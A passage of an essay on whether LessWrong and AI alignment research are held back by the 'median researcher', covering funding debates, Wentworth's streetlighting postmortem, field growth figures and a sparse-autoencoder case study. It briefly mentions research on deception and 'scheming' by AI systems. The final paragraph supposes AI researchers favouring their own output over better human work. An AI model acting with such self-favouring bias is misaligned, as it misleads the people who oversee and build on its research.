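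Two commenters disputed the claim about statistics and economics. One was certain that a person could earn plenty of karma and become a well-respected poster without knowing either subject. The other thought that the norms at most require members to be able, in principle, to follow a statistical argument, and admitted to knowing classical mechanics better than statistics. Even that weaker norm is useful, because an expert's objection on a forum appears under the post, where readers who would never have spotted the flaw can follow the explanation. Commenters on Wentworth's post exposed the weakness of the IQ comparison this way. The post still reached 157 karma, although some of those votes may have come before the criticism.

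A more serious objection came from a commenter who worried about fields that could never have a replication crisis because their claims don't allow one. LessWrong, the commenter wrote, "sometimes strays a little close to this camp." The commenter was less worried about a field in which failed replications wreck careers, arguing that such a field is confused but has the right spirit and will eventually get things right.

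Someone replied by asking how that had worked out for parapsychology. The commenter defended parapsychologists, who had turned a common experience, the feeling of floating out of one's body during sleep, into a prediction that a sleeper who floated out could read a hidden number. In a 1968 experiment by Charles Tart, one subject read the number. The result prompted much further work but didn't replicate, even though the people involved seemed to expect it to.

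The example supports the commenter on one point and the critic on another. Because the claim was testable, everyone else could find out it was wrong. But the commenter also praised a parapsychologist's careful experiments while conceding that the parapsychologist drew the wrong larger conclusions from them, so a community can run good tests and still keep its beliefs. Another reader made a similar point about psychology, where a prominent figure called critics of the field's methods "methodological terrorists". A community needs testable claims to discover its mistakes, but they aren't enough. LessWrong posts that report experiments or make dated forecasts offer such claims, while posts like Wentworth's, which explain why a whole field behaves as it does, mostly don't.

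### Better instruments or better statistics

DirectedEvolution, the commenter from biomedicine, questioned whether the skills that LessWrong prizes matter much. Biomedical researchers may spend decades building tools that get a "crushingly obvious signal" out of a biological system, and until then their data are only hints. On this view, people who don't do research professionally and spend their time on fine points of method in other people's papers may be streetlighting, or working where progress is easy instead of on what matters most.

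Power calculations give this some support. If a better instrument halves the total spread of the measurements, a difference of half a standard deviation becomes a full one, and a study needs 17 people per group instead of 64. Refining the analysis is unlikely to reduce the sample size that much. But a better instrument can only remove measurement error, and in psychology much of the spread comes from real differences between people, so statistics will still matter there.

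Garrett Baker used the same argument to support the opposite conclusion. The signal presumably has to be so obvious because the median researcher needs convincing. Sharper researchers can see much earlier where the evidence points, and then have to make the case "stupidly obvious" for everyone else. Making a medical advance even one year sooner could save many lives.

This is plausible where experts see the answer early, but the need to convince the median researcher isn't the only cause of delay. DirectedEvolution gave the example of Alzheimer's disease, where companies that have spent decades on a strategy have good financial reasons to try it again even if an informed person would be sceptical. A better-informed community would recognise an unpromising strategy sooner, but it would still need money and laboratories to try a different one.

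### The site's own verdict

LessWrong also has a slower filter, an annual review in which users vote on which posts at least a year old have held up. For 2024 they nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts, and 94 people wrote reviews. The reviewer who thought influence was far more concentrated than Wentworth supposes voted no on Wentworth's post. Another gave it +4 because it seemed important for the question of how to develop good intellectuals, and would have given it +9, the highest vote, if Wentworth had argued it better.

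## AI alignment research as a test of the claim

Alignment researchers want methods that will still work on AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. Some work on mathematical theories of how agents pursue goals, while others run experiments on existing models, such as examining a model's internals for signs of deception.

Wentworth raised a "median researcher" problem in alignment more than a year before he devoted a post to it. In July 2023 he wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that alignment grantmakers, who used to have more money than good projects, were running out of money. When a reader asked in the comments about public funding, Wentworth replied that he would rather have no funding at all.

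### What $100 billion would do

Another reader asked how $100 billion a year could leave the field making less progress. The reader argued that even a very wasteful system gets more done than hobbyists, and that 300 perfectly coordinated people would achieve far less against cancer than today's researchers do.

Wentworth found it plausible that cutting cancer funding to a tenth would mainly raise the share of drugs that pass clinical trials, with almost no harm to patients. He expected worse in alignment, where people whose projects were about alignment in name only would soon make up more than 90% of the field. They would determine which work spread, and then who got grants, by standards unrelated to usefulness. Cancer research still makes steady progress because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Nobody can yet run a comparable test of whether an alignment method will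 work on a system far more capable than today's.

The two sides disagreed because one was counting the good researchers and the other was looking at their share of the field. Suppose a field has 600 researchers, 300 of whom can judge its work, and government money brings in another 5,400, of whom 540 can. The number of good judges rises from 300 to 840, but their share falls from 50% to 14%, far below the 37.5% that the sound paper needed in the first worked example. These numbers are invented, but they show how a field can gain good researchers and still get worse at picking out good work.

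Wentworth explained why the share matters with a parable. A farmer catches a leprechaun and makes him point out the tree where he buried his gold. The farmer ties a ribbon around the tree, gets the leprechaun to promise not to remove it, and goes home for a shovel. When he returns, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Good research can likewise continue in a field full of bad research, but competent researchers struggle to find one another, and an official who consults a random expert will usually get bad advice.

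One reader asked whether Wentworth had more than anecdotal evidence and offered a simpler model, in which a field's quality depends on how much feedback it gets from reality, who joins early and how many secure research jobs it has. The reader cited France, which has more secure, publicly funded research posts per head than most countries and had won 13 Fields Medals in mathematics, against 15 for the much larger United States. Someone else objected that mathematics is almost the opposite of alignment. A proof can be checked line by line, but an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. That seems right, and it makes France a poor guide to what public money would do for alignment.

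Machine learning is a closer comparison. One commenter pointed out that the field is huge, gets much of its money from governments and still makes good progress, perhaps because experiments give quick feedback and the top conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions. But public money accounts for only part of that progress. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says university researchers formalised many of the basic methods, while Google and OpenAI later produced the advances behind today's language models.

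Wentworth also believed that private funders had mostly understood alignment well enough to pick out useful work. A commenter who had talked to funders disagreed, saying they mostly relied on superficial markers and rarely looked closely at technical details. If so, private funding has the same weakness Wentworth feared in public funding, though on a smaller scale.

No government has come close to spending $100 billion a year on alignment. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year. Even at a million dollars each, they would cost $600 million, less than 1% of that sum. The largest technical team in the analysis, with 50 people, is the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose main technical work is evaluating AI models. In the United States, Transformer reports, federal agencies have little interest in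 alignment research, so most organisations depend on donors. The best known donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Governments have paid for evaluators and some research grants, but not enough to show whether a large influx of money would have the effect Wentworth predicted.

### Alice and Bob

By December 2024 Wentworth thought the field had gone wrong and that governments had contributed little to this. *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers are streetlighting instead of working on problems that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

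His main explanation is a story about two new graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a human judge find the truth. He gets some small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him.

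Alice and the funders both judge the work correctly, since she has made no progress and Bob has something to show. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 30% of the remaining researchers on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones have enough results to stay. After three years, about 26 people are working on easy problems and one on a hard problem. Teaching everyone to recognise good work wouldn't change this unless funders were also willing to pay for years without results. The process is more like Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of laboratories than the median researcher problem.

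Wentworth blamed the typical researcher's judgement in November, but in the Postmortem, published in December, he mostly blames the typical researcher's inability to make progress. He complains that the field recruits mainly through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In his view these clubs attract fairly standard science and engineering undergraduates, who see no way into the hard problems. He wants people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. If such people had a 60% chance of getting results each year, 11 of the 50 who started on hard problems would still be there after three years.

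The two explanations can reinforce each other. Wentworth describes a third newcomer, Carol, who glimpses the real difficulty, flinches and goes back to easier work. She rarely asks whether that work helps, because the people around her treat it as useful. He therefore wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, where people would win approval for working on the hard problems.

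Commenters disagreed about whether Carol exists. One said that researchers used to admit openly that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat. Another thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem, and doubted that Wentworth could persuade them otherwise. Both were generalising from people they had met. If the first recollection is accurate, it suggests that incentives influenced those researchers, because they knew they were avoiding the real problems.

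### What the reviewers made of it

The Postmortem went through the same annual review as the November post. One reviewer gave it −4, partly for getting facts wrong about the technical background of trainees at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, which also fits poorly with the idea that the field accepts anyone. The reviewer guessed that the post got its 328 karma because it was provocative. If so, Wentworth's complaint about what spreads in the field itself spread largely for reasons other than accuracy.

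The same reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because a problem half as important but ten times as tractable can be the better choice. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. The story of Alice and Bob would look the same in that case, so it can't show that the field is working on the wrong problems. He bases that claim on arguments in other posts, which he asks readers to take as given.

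A second reviewer dismissed the post as "armchair psychologizing" about opponents and found the advice to recruit smarter people uninteresting. A third gave it +4 and praised its accounts of streetlighting, flinching and recruitment, but thought researchers could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

### Leaders, funders and friends

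Some people in the field worry more about its most respected members than its median ones. One commenter argued that if researchers are bad at assessing alignment work, they will start to aim for work that others recognise as good. High-status researchers then decide what counts as good, and newcomers gain status by doing that kind of work and adopting those researchers' beliefs. The commenter suggested competitions in which judges compare anonymous proposals point by point.

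The distribution of funding supports this view, which is nearly the reverse of Wentworth's claim. Among safety papers at three major machine learning conferences, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, while 10 credit the next most credited philanthropic funder. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Companies also influence what their staff study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get permission to publish. Funders and employers could have this influence even if the median researcher were a good judge.

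Transformer complains more broadly that the field is too closed. Many of its researchers live, work and socialise together, mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and rely on the same few funders. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. It quotes a 2025 paper that compares studies of "scheming" by AI systems with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. The paper warns that worried researchers may read too much into apparently rogue behaviour, especially when a small, tight-knit group writes most of the studies. Academics who study language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods.

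Closeness has advantages in a field that moves this fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a safety organisation, says that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world." But Wentworth's separate community would make the isolation worse. One of the organisers of ILIAD, the theory conference he holds up as a model, thought his blanket dismissal of mainstream work was silly and risked antagonising people. Another researcher sympathetic to theory offered good advice for a group that plans to judge its own work: those who disagree with the mainstream have to show it or do better, and turning an idea into an experiment is one of the main ways to avoid fooling oneself.

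### Twice the researchers, a hundred times the papers

The field has been growing fast enough for a change in the typical researcher to matter. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time technical researchers grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Its author estimated team sizes partly from staff pages and called the final figures intuitive guesses. A reader noticed that later versions kept raising the figures for past years and suspected an undercount.

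Publications have grown much faster. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Part of the rise reflects the growth of machine learning, but safety's share of accepted papers also rose about 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a known link to an established safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with available text.

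So most of the people now publishing on safety come from outside the community that Wentworth was criticising. He would expect the field's standards to slip, but outsiders may be better trained in experimental method than the people they are joining. The topics fit his complaint somewhat better. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, while agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, accounts for 27. But conference counts leave out much of the theoretical work, because theorists often publish on forums. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) also covers forum posts, but it says it captures mostly "legible work on legible problems", and any such survey will miss less legible work like Alice's.

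### The case of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct test, because researchers found serious weaknesses in a popular method and others had to decide what to do about it. When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number in the list rarely stands for a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites each list **x** as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

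**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + *z*₃**d**₃ + …

For any input, almost all the weights *z* are zero. Training rewards the network for reproducing **x** accurately while using few directions. Researchers hope that each direction **d** will match a concept people can name, such as legal terminology, but they have no list of the model's true concepts to check against.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that were not in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, did this almost perfectly. A detector that used a single direction from the autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 directions could,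 but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere and speculated that the field was over-invested in sparse autoencoders.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could also match the autoencoders' apparent successes, such as spotting poor-quality data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they admit that they were repeatedly misled by promising results until they looked harder for a strong baseline. The two groups shared at least two members, so their findings aren't fully independent.

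Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind test showed. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly might not produce a better detector of harmful requests. A DeepMind researcher replied that the team had changed direction because of several failed applications and a growing list of technical flaws. Marks accepted much of that evidence but thought some of it counted against interpretability as a whole.

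Later work raised doubts about the field's own measures of success. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The researchers then compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random ones:

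| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something real. It doesn't prove that ordinary autoencoders find nothing real, because the partly random versions could still learn something. Another problem is that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in the interpretability scores to how researchers set up the automated scoring.

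Researchers didn't abandon sparse autoencoders. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies, 119 of them from 2025 or 2026. They warn against reading this as a growth curve, because they dated papers by their latest published version. Continuing to use the method also doesn't mean ignoring the criticism. Smith and colleagues themselves still considered it useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models. Lamsiyah and colleagues now advise anyone who wants to detect a known concept to start with a well-tuned probe, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes comparisons with probes and randomly chosen features.

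This is a much better record than psychology's. Serious criticism appeared within about two years of the 2023 papers that made the method popular, and it came from well-known researchers who had hoped for the opposite result. The criticism also spread, and LessWrong's moderators promoted the DeepMind report partly because it reported negative results. As with failed replications, readers didn't need much expertise to see the point, since a simpler method had worked better. Wentworth could reply that detecting harmful requests is the kind of problem researchers choose because it is easy to study, and that nobody can run such a comparison on the problems he cares about most.

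AI systems are also starting to work as researchers, which could change who the median researcher is. If they preferred their own output to better human work, that bias would matter a great deal once they chose which alignment research to build on.
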